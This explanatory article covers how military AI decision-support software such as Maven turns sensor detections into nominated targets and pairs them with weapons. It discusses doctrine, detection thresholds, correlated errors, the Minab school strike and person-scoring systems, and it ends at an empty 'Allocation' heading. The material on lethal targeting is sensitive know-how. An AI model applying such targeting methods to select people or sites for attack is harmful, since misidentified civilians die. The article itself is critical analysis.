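# Target nomination and effector pairing in military AI decision-support software

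## What do "target nomination" and "effector pairing" mean?

Target nomination and effector pairing are two steps armed forces take in choosing what to attack and how. In target nomination, somebody proposes an object, a place or a person for attack. In effector pairing, somebody matches that target with a means of acting on it, such as a gun, a missile, an aircraft or an electronic jammer. Long before artificial intelligence was used for either step, staff officers did both with folders, databases, spreadsheets and meetings. Makers of targeting software adopted much of their vocabulary, sometimes changing its meaning.

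An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to gather information and recommend options, while a person makes the formal decision. The best-known American example is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which runs on a Palantir platform. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) found no single clean definition in the literature and instead lists six functions of such systems: they take in many kinds of data, generate information for individual users, let users build their own displays, automate steps in carrying out a decision, share one body of knowledge among all users, and connect directly to existing systems. Automating steps that follow a decision goes further than "support" suggests. One example in the paper is software that writes a target assignment and sends it to the unit concerned.

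### Targets and kill chains

The 2018 edition of *Joint Publication 3-60*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine on joint targeting (targeting that involves more than one military service), defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that the force is considering for engagement or other action. A target can be a facility, an individual, a piece of equipment, an organization or something virtual. A bridge, for example, matters because enemy supply trucks cross it, and its importance depends on how much its loss would help the commander reach a stated objective.

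The official American definition of a target used to be blunter. The *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) quoted it as an area, complex or installation "planned for capture or destruction". The guide added that targeteers (targeting specialists) should extend the definition to people and equipment, and to disruption and neutralization as well as destruction. So over twenty years the word's meaning shifted from things the military planned to capture or destroy to things it was considering acting on.

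NATO's definition of a target is broader still. A formal US reservation printed in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) sets the US and NATO definitions side by side. For NATO, a target is any area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can use a lethal or non-lethal capability to create a psychological or physical effect, including a change in someone's attitudes. This definition doesn't require the person to work for the enemy. The United States had already entered a reservation to the earlier doctrine from NATO (2016), objecting to targeting "against a range of actors" and saying that its own joint targeting was only ever against a named adversary in an approved plan or order. Germany read the 2021 text as limiting targets to the adversary and entered a reservation against that limit. A German and an American officer in one coalition headquarters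 could therefore disagree about whether a neutral mayor is a "target" when nobody is proposing to harm him.

"Kill chain" is the informal name for the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide it into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Sensors detect something, analysts work out what and where it is, and sensors keep watch on it. In the "target" step, staff choose a means, check restrictions and weigh risks, and someone decides. A unit then strikes, and analysts judge what happened. The U.S. Air Force described a similar six-step cycle in 1998, and noted that a full cycle could take anything from minutes to weeks and that humans, machines or both might perform any function in it.

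Doctrine also sorts targeting by timing. In deliberate targeting, planners schedule attacks on known targets for a set time or keep them ready on call. In dynamic targeting, staff handle targets that come up during current operations, usually within the 24-hour period under way. Some of these targets are unexpected, while others were already on a list but nobody had picked them for that day. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigor in both cases but concede that staff may know less about a dynamic target before they strike it.

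### The joint targeting cycle

US doctrine arranges all this work in six phases:

1. The commander sets objectives and issues guidance, which covers priorities and says who may validate targets.
2. Staff develop targets. They study the enemy's systems, build a folder on each candidate, check it, and rank the ones that qualify.
3. Staff analyze capabilities: which means could produce the desired effect, how much of each it would take (weaponeering), and what harm to civilians might follow (collateral damage estimation).
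4. The commander approves, rejects or changes the draft list of targets, and subordinate commands assign forces to them.
5. Units plan their missions in detail and carry them out. The find-fix-track sequence of dynamic targeting runs here.
6. Analysts assess the results and recommend whether to strike again.

Nomination belongs mostly to phase 2 and pairing to phases 3 and 4. Staffs run several phases at once rather than in strict numerical order, and in dynamic targeting they may handle nomination, checking and pairing in one short conversation.

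### One target's path through the lists

In a hypothetical case, an intelligence analyst in the air component (the part of a joint force that runs its air operations) notices that army tankers fill up every night at a fuel depot outside a port.

The analyst submits the depot as a target development nomination, claiming only that it deserves study. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), an instruction more detailed than the general doctrine, allows any combatant command, service or agency to make such a nomination. Staff open an electronic folder under a unique identifier and begin recording what the depot does, why it matters, which of its elements are critical, and what civilian objects stand nearby. Independent reviewers then either return the folder with their reasons or accept the depot as a candidate, which means it can go on the candidate target list.

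The commander may now ask the intelligence agencies to vet the depot, which means assessing how confident they are that its description in the folder is accurate. Vetting is optional. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that its importance "cannot be overstated" and recommended against skipping it. But in 2018 they advised vetting only targets that carry a high risk of mischaracterization or that may have both civilian and military uses, because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies.

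In the next step, validation, a board or a designated officer checks the depot against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may use force), and a legal adviser makes a recommendation. The candidate becomes a "target", in the strict sense of the 2016 instruction, only after validation. If no restrictions apply, it goes on the joint target list. If the force expects to need the depot's pumping station itself next month, for example, the depot is still a valid military target but goes on the restricted target list, with a note of what units may not do to it, why, for how long, and who can lift the restriction.

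The joint and restricted lists together form what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call a "menu". Nobody has yet chosen to strike anything on it, and the Joint Chiefs distinguish targets that are valid for planning from those that are valid for engagement. The choice starts when the air component wants the depot hit on a particular day and puts it on its target nomination list. Other components submit their own lists. Staff, usually in the air operations center, merge these into a draft of the joint integrated prioritized target list, which the joint force commander approves. The draft often holds more targets than the force can reach, so planners draw a cut line across it. The line is an estimate, so units may never get to some targets above it and may strike some below it if priorities change.

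For air operations, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco allot about 24 hours of a notional 72-hour planning cycle to target development and nomination. The target list locks 36 hours before execution, and adding a target after that is hard because one late addition disrupts the assignments of many aircraft. They also report that staffs have recently done most of this coordination in Excel and PowerPoint, in copies that become inconsistent.

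A 2024 edition has replaced the 2018 doctrine, but the public cannot read it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart from March 2025, notes that web access to current joint publications requires a government access card. The procedure seems to have survived. According to the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026), students still learn the six phases, write target development nominations, sort targets into joint and restricted lists, and produce an approved prioritized list. Smaller changes in wording or authority could well have happened out of public view.

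### Why the no-strike list is not a target list

The no-strike list affects every step of that path but is not part of it. It contains objects and entities that international law or the rules of engagement protect from attack, such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and the embassies of countries that are not fighting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that it is not a target list, because the entries on it are not targets.

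The restricted list is easy to confuse with the no-strike list. A depot on the restricted list is a lawful target with conditions attached, and the headquarters that set the conditions can remove them. A hospital's legal protection depends on what people are doing in the building, not on a headquarters' decision. If the enemy turns a school into a barracks, the school can lose its protection and enter target development. A candidate target that fails validation may also end up on the no-strike list.

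Allies differ on when protection ends. Under NATO doctrine, a hospital that an adversary uses as a command post stays protected as long as it still treats patients. The United States rejects that language in another of its reservations. It holds that an object is either a military objective or not, and that military use ends the protection even if the hospital still treats patients.

The lists became sharply distinct only over time. For the 1991 Gulf War, US Central Command kept what the U.S. Air Force recorded as a "joint no-fire target list", which mixed archaeological and religious sites with economic and politically sensitive ones. Analysts also searched six miles around each main target for schools, hospitals and mosques. The changes listed in the 2018 doctrine include a clarification of how target lists relate to the no-strike list.

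A no-strike list also has to be current. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a possible failure in which one headquarters moves an object from the target list to the no-strike list, another keeps working from an old copy, and civilians die. The list must be complete as well. The law protects a school whether or not anyone has listed it, but a program that checks proposed targets only against the list will not flag a school the list omits.

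### The two meanings of "nomination"

The analyst nominated the depot before anyone had checked it, and the air component nominated it again after a lawyer and a validation authority had. The first step is officially called "target development nomination" and the second "target nomination", but people often drop the word "development".

In 1998 the U.S. Air Force tried to separate nomination from validation with a table of their characteristics. The table describes validation as internal, continuous and small in scale, a checklist that covers the law of armed conflict, collateral damage, no-fire lists and conflicts with friendly operations. It describes nomination as external, large in scale, and formal but flexible. Nomination passes between components, is part of decision-making, and "needs acceptance" from somebody else. On that reading, the people who validate the depot decide whether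 the force may attack it, and the people who nominate it ask a commander to choose it over other targets.

The distinction is good, but the same guide does not apply it consistently. The passage on validation describes a check on "all nominated targets", so nomination must come before validation, but a few pages later nomination means giving the commander a list of "specific validated targets". Current teaching also uses the term for more than one step. In successive exercises at the Joint Targeting School, students create target development nominations, then "nominate" targets to the joint and restricted lists, then nominate targets from those lists to the draft prioritized list.

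| Where the word appears | What someone nominates | Validated already? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff, step 1 of the 2016 instruction | An entity, for development | No |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff, step 6 of the same instruction | A listed target, for engagement | Yes |
| U.S. Air Force, passage on validation | A target that now needs checking | No |
| U.S. Air Force, passage on nomination | A target on a list for the commander | Yes |
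| Joint Targeting School, exercise on the joint target list | A developed entity, for listing | No, or only just |

Vendors of targeting software use "nominate" in yet another sense, typically to mean promoting a detection to a target. For example, an algorithm marks a shape in an image as a probable vehicle, and an operator or a program then adds it to a targeting queue. This resembles the analyst's early proposal about the depot, but there is no folder, and the detection is called a "target" before anyone has validated it.

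US doctrine is inconsistent about when an entity becomes a target. Under the general definition, an entity that someone is considering for engagement is already a target, while under the 2016 instruction it is only a candidate until validation. Both definitions come from the Joint Chiefs, so a vendor using the first and a critic using the second can both cite doctrine correctly.

This ambiguity makes counts of nominations misleading. A report that software "nominated" a thousand targets in a day could mean a thousand unchecked items in an analyst's inbox, or a thousand validated targets put to a commander for attack.

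### Effector pairing and its synonyms

In physiology, an effector is a muscle or gland that acts when a nerve signal reaches it. In military use, an effector is likewise at the end of a chain that begins with a sensor. The Joint Chiefs of Staff generally write "capability", "asset" or "weapon" instead, but pairing appears throughout their doctrine, starting with the definition of targeting as selecting and prioritizing targets and "matching the appropriate response to them".

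In phase 3, staff look for a target's vulnerabilities and assign to each one a capability that could exploit it. They record each combination as an "asset target interaction". For the depot, the list might include a guided bomb on the pump house, rockets on the storage tanks and a cyber operation against the control system. Staff then strike out the combinations that are not feasible. The doctrine gives the example of a weapon that would work on a target in a country where the force has no authority to use lethal means. Staff estimate the wider effects of the remaining combinations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe these estimates as a "pairing of forces against targets" under particular conditions and caution planners against reusing them under others. The estimates do not cover whether the aircraft would survive the trip.

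Planners don't commit aircraft until phase 4, when they assign the job to actual units with actual stocks of munitions. The units may strike in a different order from the approved list. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco distinguish "weaponeering" from this later step, which they call "allocation". Software terms tend to blur the distinction. "Effector pairing", "weapon-target pairing" and "match effectors" can all mean that a program recommends a type of munition, that it picks a particular battery that has the munition and is in range, or that it does both. The difference matters because choosing a munition depends on physics and expected damage, while choosing a battery also uses resources that another target may need.

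### The dispute over the words

Critics say this vocabulary softens or hides a decision to kill. "Nominate" suggests candidates for a prize or an office, and "effector" avoids naming the weapon. "The system nominated the entity and paired it with an effector" could describe a program that picked out a man as a target and a missile to use against him.

The critics' complaint about this language is fair, but it applies to decades of military staff writing, and software companies adopted the language late. Military doctrine contains stronger examples than the vendors' material does. An individual is one of the five official types of target entity. The 2016 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff refers to limits on when or how a unit may "service" a target. In planning documents, a bomb falling on a building is an asset target interaction.

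Defenders answer that the words mark real limits of authority. The U.S. Air Force told its targeteers in 1998 that they nominate and suggest options but do not direct operations. The analyst who nominates the depot cannot order a strike on it, and a staff needs some word for a person who may propose but not decide.

Defenders of the term "effector" point out that many of the means it covers are not weapons. In a September 2003 operation in Afghanistan that the Joint Chiefs of Staff use as a model, teams put up posters and broadcast radio warnings to keep civilians away before a gunship attack killed eight fighters. Under the Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology*, staffs keep separate lists of threat targets, friendly entities and neutral entities, and the process begins with an "entity development nomination". An officer who wants to arrange a meeting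 with a neutral mayor has good reason to prefer terms that do not imply an attack.

The defense of "nominate" depends on the checks that follow it. For the depot, independent reviewers, a lawyer, a validation authority and a commander could each refuse. If a software company puts the same word on a button that moves a detection most of the way to a strike, the word still suggests a mere proposal, but the people who could have rejected it may no longer be involved. The defense of "effector" holds for a headquarters that weighs broadcasts and jammers alongside bombs. Where a system mostly pairs targets with artillery, "howitzer" would be just as accurate and more informative.

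## How does software turn sensor data into a nominated target?

A headquarters might use software such as the Maven Smart System to look for an enemy's mobile missile launcher parked beside a barn. A satellite photographs the area, and a program draws a box around the launcher and labels it. Staff see the box on a map, alongside any other information they have about the barn, and check the launcher against the commander's priorities and the no-strike list. Someone then clicks on the box to create a target record.

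*XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, a mid-2023 Field Artillery Association paper by one of the corps's targeting officers, outlines how the corps turns sensor data into nominated targets. The corps is the Army headquarters where soldiers and companies developed Maven through a series of exercises. BAS-T, short for Broad Area Surveillance – Targeting, is the tool that detects equipment in satellite images.

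### Gathering the data

The software takes in drone video, satellite images, radar returns, intercepted signals and written reports, mostly in incompatible formats. At US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, 179 sources fed Maven in 2024 and more have been added since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by the Washington think tank CSIS. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that before such software his people spent about 97% of their time assembling the data and 3% analyzing it. At this stage, the software produces one map on which each item has a place and a time.

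A shared map can also make old information look current. On February 28, 2026, a strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, killed scores of children. The school had once been part of a military base. Between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off, three public entrances were opened, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt, according to the law and security site Just Security. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's target coding still labeled it as part of the base, and Central Command officers reportedly drew up strike coordinates from that coding without checking it against current images.

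An American analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but noted them in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Axios' *Palantir fights Pentagon over key intelligence contract* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the Defense Intelligence Agency had spent eight years developing a replacement for a Cold War-era intelligence system.

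Accounts differ on whether the software warned users about old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that the target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency" (relayed in The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). According to American press reports summarized by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix News, 2026), some Central Command staff had expected Maven itself to flag outdated or inconsistent records. Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in one tool and the staff relied on another.

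Albergotti (2026) also writes, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that reviewers who noticed an anomaly would normally have requested a computer comparison of old and new images of the site. But reviewers with only outdated information had little reason to notice an anomaly.

### Detecting objects

Next, a computer-vision model, a program trained on labeled examples to recognize objects in pictures, searches the images. For each image, it produces a set of boxes, each with a location, a class such as "towed artillery", and a score. The corps runs such models on ordinary optical images and on synthetic-aperture radar, which builds a picture from radar echoes and so works at night and through cloud. The object classes include missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships.

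The case for automating this step rests mostly on the volume of imagery. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Software can scan all of it, leaving analysts to accept or reject the boxes it draws, which appear on every authorized user's screen as soon as the model has processed the image.

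A model can fail badly on scenes unlike the ones it learned from. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a model that learned to find tanks in European or winter scenes and then has to find them in a desert. A model that learned from sharp images may also receive only blurry ones in combat. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers using Maven saw detection get worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. That work depended on somebody noticing the problem, which is harder in a war than in an exercise because the staff often can't find out where the targets really were.

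Decoys pose a different problem because a detector can match the shape correctly and still misidentify the object, as when it labels an inflatable launcher beside the barn "launcher". Better images of the same kind may not help much, since the decoy's makers built it to look right in them.

The corps uses its analysts' accept-or-reject decisions to improve the models. Analysts can reject a wrong box, but this feedback doesn't cover launchers the models miss, because there is no box to review. To learn about those misses, someone has to search whole images by hand or place equipment in known positions, as the corps does with training targets on its own ranges.

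### Confidence scores and thresholds

The score on a box usually runs from 0 to 1. Users or developers set a threshold, say 0.8, and the software shows only boxes that score above it. With a lower threshold, the software shows more of the real launchers but also more farm machinery mislabeled as launchers.

Developers can sometimes adjust a detector's scores so that, in a particular set of test images, 95% of the objects scored 0.95 are launchers. In a different place, the same score may not mean a 95% chance that the object is a launcher. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that classifiers can give wrong answers with high confidence, and that operators generally have no tool for identifying when this is likely. Even a detector that works exactly as well in the field as in the test can mislead operators, because real launchers are rare.

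Suppose an area contains 100,000 objects, of which 100 are launchers. The detector finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. (These numbers are invented for the arithmetic.)

- Correct flags: 90% of 100, or 90.
- False flags: 1% of 99,900, or 999.
- Share of flags that are right: 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%.

So more than nine in ten flags are wrong, even though the detector classifies 99% of all objects correctly. If the developers had tested it on images in which half the objects were launchers, 99% of its flags would have been right. That figure would be accurate for the test, but quoting it to a commander searching a whole province would mislead him, because launchers make up a much smaller share of the objects there.

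A higher threshold reduces false flags but misses more real targets. Suppose it cuts the false flags to 0.1% of ordinary objects but finds only 70 launchers. Now there are 70 correct flags and about 100 false ones, so 41% are correct, and the force has missed 30 launchers instead of 10. Which setting is better depends on how the flags will be used. A low threshold is reasonable for deciding where to point a drone, but it would be a terrible basis for a strike.

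Choosing where to search can raise the share of correct flags more than adjusting the threshold. If other intelligence narrows the search to 1,000 objects that include 50 launchers, the original detector produces 45 correct flags and about 10 false ones, and 83% of its flags are correct.

### Combining sources

In data fusion, software links reports from different sensors that seem to concern the same object. It combines them into a single record, ideally with a more accurate location and a more certain label. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a Palantir product, MetaConstellation, that draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media posts, and can notify users when conditions they have set are met.

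Fusion can look very effective in the launcher example. If all 1,089 flagged objects go through a second check that is as accurate as the first and whose errors are independent of the first's, it keeps 81 of the 90 real launchers (90%) and about 10 of the 999 false flags (1%). The share of flags that are correct rises from 8% to 89%, but the force loses 9 more launchers, so it misses 19 in all.

The result depends on the words "nothing to do with". Suppose instead that in a share *s* of cases the second check repeats the first one's answer, right or wrong, because the same thing drives both, and is independent in the rest. On its own the second check is exactly as good as before: it still finds 90% of launchers and wrongly flags 1% of other objects. After both checks, though, the numbers are:

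- launchers left = 90 × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.9)
- false flags left = 999 × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.01)

| Share of cases in which the second check repeats the first | Launchers left | False flags left | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| 1% | 81 | 20 | 80% |
| 5% | 81 | 59 | 58% |
| 10% | 82 | 109 | 43% |
| 50% | 86 | 504 | 14% |
| 100% | 90 | 999 | 8% |

An independent check passes only one false flag in a hundred. If a check shares the error behind even 1% of false flags, the number that pass doubles. At 10%, most of the flags that pass are wrong.

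In practice, separate sources can share errors. A good decoy has metal parts to fool the radar and a heater to fool the infrared camera. Two models trained on the same labeled images may both mistake the same kind of crane for a launcher. Two reports that look separate may both rely on one old database entry, and an analyst who checks a detection by looking at the same blurry picture provides little independent confirmation.

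Errors can also overlap inside a single program. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, describes a study of AI targeting methods that rejected naïve Bayes because it treats an object's speed, altitude and heading as unrelated. These tend to vary together, so the method can count what is nearly one piece of evidence as three.

Fusion can still help. Radar may expose a painted plywood launcher that fools a camera, and a disagreement between sensors is a good reason to look again. But testers can't calculate the combined accuracy from each sensor's accuracy alone. They have to test both sensors against the same decoys and clutter and count how often they fail together.

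### From a detection to a target record

The software or the staff then check the object against the commander's guidance. The corps's officer names three documents, all approved by the commander in advance: a high-payoff target list, which says which targets are most worth attacking; target selection standards, which say how accurate and recent a report must be; and an attack guidance matrix, which says how and when to attack each type of target. This leaves a smaller set of detections that meet the commander's criteria.

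He calls this step "vetting and validation", but it covers less than the joint procedure used for the fuel depot. The corps's three documents mainly show whether the commander wants this type of object attacked and whether the report is good enough. The staff must also check a no-strike list, which is not one of the three documents.

Even with a current and complete no-strike list, the comparison can miss a protected site because of how the list records its location or because the target's position is wrong. Suppose the list stores a hospital as a single point and the software warns of anything within 100 meters of it. A vehicle outside a ward 150 meters from that point will produce no warning. A 60-meter error in the vehicle's recorded position could also prevent a warning, even if the vehicle is actually within 100 meters of the point.

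The software then ranks the remaining detections in a queue according to some rule. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, Maven helped identify top-priority targets in the 2026 air campaign against Iran. A queue can be ordered by how important the targets are or by how likely they are to be real, and the two orders can differ. For example, a possible command vehicle with a low confidence score may matter more than a truck identified with certainty. Users who don't know which rule produced the queue may take a high rank as evidence that the identification is sound.

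The last step is promotion, in which a user moves a detection into the targeting workflow. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated it at a Palantir conference in March 2026, in a talk titled *Multi-Domain AI*. It takes a left click, a right click and another left click. This creates a record on a board whose columns run from planning to completion, and the record moves across them as people make decisions.

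Those clicks change the object's status without adding any evidence about it. They can even remove some if the new record keeps the label "launcher" but drops the score, the time of the image or the analyst's doubts. The record can also become outdated. If the launcher drives off and another satellite finds it elsewhere, the board may show two launchers, one of them at the now-empty spot beside a barn.

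### Finding launchers and scoring people

Some systems nominate people, which is a harder problem. Wood and colleagues describe Lavender, an Israeli system, as a database of people with a risk score for each. The score is based on patterns of calls and messages, social media connections and frequent changes of address. The system flags the highest-scoring people for possible lethal action. Public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts.

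Someone who doubts a launcher detection can order a sharper image, send a drone or wait to see if the object moves, and a picture can often settle the question. Membership of an armed group isn't visible in a picture, so the software infers it from clues such as contacts and addresses. The resulting score measures how closely a person's behavior resembles that of people somebody has already labeled as fighters. A fighter's brother, his doctor and a journalist who interviews him may have many of the same contacts. Changes of address are least useful as a clue during a war, when the army most wants to use them, because bombing makes whole families move repeatedly.

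Labels are also less reliable for fighters than for launchers. People labelling pictures of launchers will rarely disagree for long, but those labelling fighters have to decide whether to include a policeman, a paymaster or someone who left the group two years ago. The model will then apply their decisions to the whole population.

Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 people are fighters, and that a scoring system somehow matches the rates in the launcher example, flagging 90% of fighters and 1% of everyone else. It flags 1,800 fighters and 980 people who aren't fighters, so about 65% of its flags are right, compared with 8% for launchers. Checking a flag against another intercept from the same phone may repeat the error if the phone now belongs to a cousin. Even a strike may not show whether the flag was right. Analysts can examine the wreckage of a destroyed launcher, but if an army records a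 dead man as a fighter because of his score, the mistake goes back into the data as a success.

Armies inferred membership in armed groups from behavior long before they had software, and human analysts working from phone records can be careless or prejudiced too. Auditors can at least test a written scoring rule. But they need to test it on people whose status investigators have established by other means, and it's hard to see where a force at war would find enough of them.

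Nominating a building can involve both imagery and inference. Gospel, the Israeli system for structures, draws on drone footage, intercepted communications and the movements of individuals and groups. The building itself is visible, but the claim that militants use it may rest on the same kind of inference as a person's score. An analyst who confirms from a photograph that the building exists has not confirmed that militants use it.

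### What language models add

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were added to this process after computer vision. In Maven, they let users ask questions in ordinary English and get quick summaries of relevant documents. CSIS, drawing on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said the models can also take in thousands of computer-vision detections and pick out patterns over time. For example, where a single detection shows a launcher beside a barn, a language model working through a month of detections and reports might find that launchers appear at barns near a particular road two days after a fuel delivery.

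An unnamed official at the agency told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. This is one person's estimate, and it covers only speed.

Reports conflict on whether these models nominate targets themselves. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran campaign. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The disagreement may be partly about wording, since the two descriptions differ little if an officer can promote a point of interest to a target with three clicks.

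Language models can make errors that a detector can't. They can hallucinate, producing fluent statements that nothing in the sources supports. They can also distort what real reports say. If one report mentions a "possible launcher" and two later reports repeat it, a summary that reads "three reports indicate a launcher" has dropped the doubt and counted one observation three times, which is another case of the shared-error problem. An analyst can check a detector's box against the image in seconds, but to check the summary she has to read all three reports, which is the work the summary was supposed to save her.

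Crifasi argues that an off-the-shelf model wouldn't understand what "destroy" means in Army targeting, which is to leave something unable to perform its main function for the rest of the mission. His example is probably out of date, since a current model can give the doctrinal definition when asked. But a user could still type "destroy" in one sense and the model answer in the other, without either meaning appearing on the screen.

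Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would limit language models to narrow jobs where hallucination is easier to contain, such as preparing versions of documents for release to allies. But there is a good argument for using them more widely as checkers, because a false alarm only takes up some of an analyst's time, while a false nomination can kill people. Albergotti points out that an internet search could have revealed the Minab school, which even appeared in Iranian business listings. Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence on targets, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. A checker can only use data it can access, however, so a model connected to the official database alone would still have missed the analyst's 2019 note.

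### What the software can't nominate

A detector with classes for launchers, guns, radars and ships will identify only those objects. It will miss the officer who decides where the launchers go and the repair contract that keeps them running, unless someone finds a way to represent those things in data. Sensors will pick up vehicles in the open more often than vehicles in garages. A system that scores people by their phone records will provide more information about those who use phones than about those who send messages by courier.

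This changes the mix of targets as well as their number. Doctrine has analysts start from the commander's objective and work toward the things that matter to it, such as a fuel depot, whereas a detector starts from what is visible. Probasco reports that Army leaders hoped Maven would let firing units choose or dismiss 1,000 targets an hour. In a June 2023 exercise, the corps gave its analysts thousands of detections to see how they coped. Staff who spend the day reviewing detected vehicles have less time for a target that takes a week of reading to understand.

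Commanders have some control over this, because developers train models to find launchers when commanders want launchers found, and the high-payoff list can move other targets up the queue. People also still build much of the target list without detectors. Albergotti reports that the military uses AI mostly for unknown or moving targets, while Central Command has compiled its list of fixed sites over decades. A force that adds detection software to an old list may therefore get fresh reports on vehicles while its records on buildings remain out of date. The enemy will also adapt by hiding real launchers and leaving decoys in the open. If nobody retrains the detector, decoys will make up a growing share of what it finds.

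## How does software match a target with a weapon?

Once the launcher beside the barn has a target record, staff have to decide what to fire at it. This step, called "pairing", includes three tasks: choosing the type and number of weapons (weaponeering), estimating the harm to the barn, a nearby farmhouse and the people inside them (collateral damage estimation), and deciding which target to use a weapon on when it is needed for several (allocation).

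Vendors often sell software for these tasks as a single package. BAE Systems, for example, advertises "optimized weapon pairing", physics-based targeting and lower collateral damage as features of one family of planning software. But the tasks depend on different data, and software is better suited to some of them than to others.

### Weaponeering

Weaponeers start from the effect the commander wants. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that the choice of weapon for a building depends on whether the aim is to disable it temporarily, disable it permanently, or destroy what is inside. The weaponeer enters the target's size, shape and hardness into a model, along with the weapon's altitude, range and angle of fall. The model then estimates either the chance that a given weapon will succeed or the number of weapons needed to reach a given chance of success.

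Suppose one bomb has a 60% chance of destroying the fuel depot's pump house. If each bomb's success is independent of the others', two bombs have an 84% chance (1 − 0.4²) and three have a 94% chance, so a commander who wants at least a 90% chance needs three.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect targeting staff to offer several weapon solutions for each aimpoint, ranked by effectiveness, so these ranked lists predate the AI products that now display them. The effectiveness estimates assume that the weapon reaches the target, so staff separately calculate how likely enemy defenses, weather or mechanical failure are to stop it on the way. If a missile has a 0.7 chance of reaching a launcher and a 0.9 chance of destroying it once there, its overall chance of success is 0.63, and a screen that shows only the 0.9 greatly overstates that chance.

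Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco judge that AI decision-support tools are "unlikely to reliably perform weaponeering" and the tactical planning that goes with it, because this work still needs experienced people. In the routine they describe, air units usually promise the operations center a set number of flights with a general-purpose weapon load, because nobody can know exactly which aircraft and weapons will be available on the day of a strike. Planners match targets to those flights. When a target needs something unusual, the planners discuss it with the unit and sometimes give the job to another one. Software can help by putting the data on weapons, crews, tankers and fuel in one place, but some of what planners need to know comes out only in those conversations.

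Computers have long done the calculations in weaponeering, so the doubt is about the choices around them, such as what effect to seek and whether a model's standard data fit this particular pump house. This judgment is also a forecast about a technology that changes quickly. The U.S. Air Force's DASH experiments, which compare software with human crews, have begun to test this kind of matching.

### Collateral damage estimation

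The US method for estimating collateral damage has five levels, which the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) names initial, general, weaponeering, refined and casualty analysis. An analyst works through them in order and stops when no further analysis is needed. The main tool is the collateral effects radius, the distance from the aimpoint within which a particular weapon could harm civilians or damage civilian objects. If no civilians or civilian objects are inside the radius, the analyst can usually stop. Otherwise, the analyst considers more specific weapons and ways to limit their effects. At the fifth level, the analyst estimates casualties from population density tables.

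Suppose the farmhouse is 120 meters from the launcher, and the radius is 200 meters for a large bomb and 80 meters for a small one. (These distances are invented.) The farmhouse is outside the small bomb's radius, but that bomb may be less likely to destroy the launcher. The weaponeer therefore has to redo the first calculation and may end up asking for two small bombs. As a result, weaponeering and damage estimation alternate, even though they are separate calculations.

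The school qualifies analysts in five days. They must score at least 80% on both a practical and a written exam or retake the whole course. An hour's introduction to automated estimation follows the exams. A procedure that people can learn in a week from tables and worksheets is a good candidate for automation, and the military already has accredited programs for it.

The inputs to a collateral damage estimate are harder to automate than the calculation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), since replaced by newer versions, states that positively identifying the target is not primarily the damage analyst's job. The analyst estimates harm around whatever the target record describes. If the record labels a school as part of a military base, the estimate covers the houses near the school but doesn't count the children inside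 as civilians. Software working from the same record would make the same mistake even if it calculated perfectly.

It is also unclear how accurate the estimates are when the target is correctly identified. Larry Lewis, a researcher on civilian harm, told Defense Daily that predicted and actual damage differ and that the Pentagon needs statistics on the difference to calibrate its tools. He rejected the view that collecting them is impractical. The Pentagon maintains that its process is rigorous and that it regularly updates the method with data from strikes. Both can be true, since the Pentagon could update its method carefully without publishing how often it was wrong. Overestimates lead commanders to pass up strikes that would have harmed nobody, and underestimates lead them to approve strikes that kill people they didn't expect to kill.

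### Allocation

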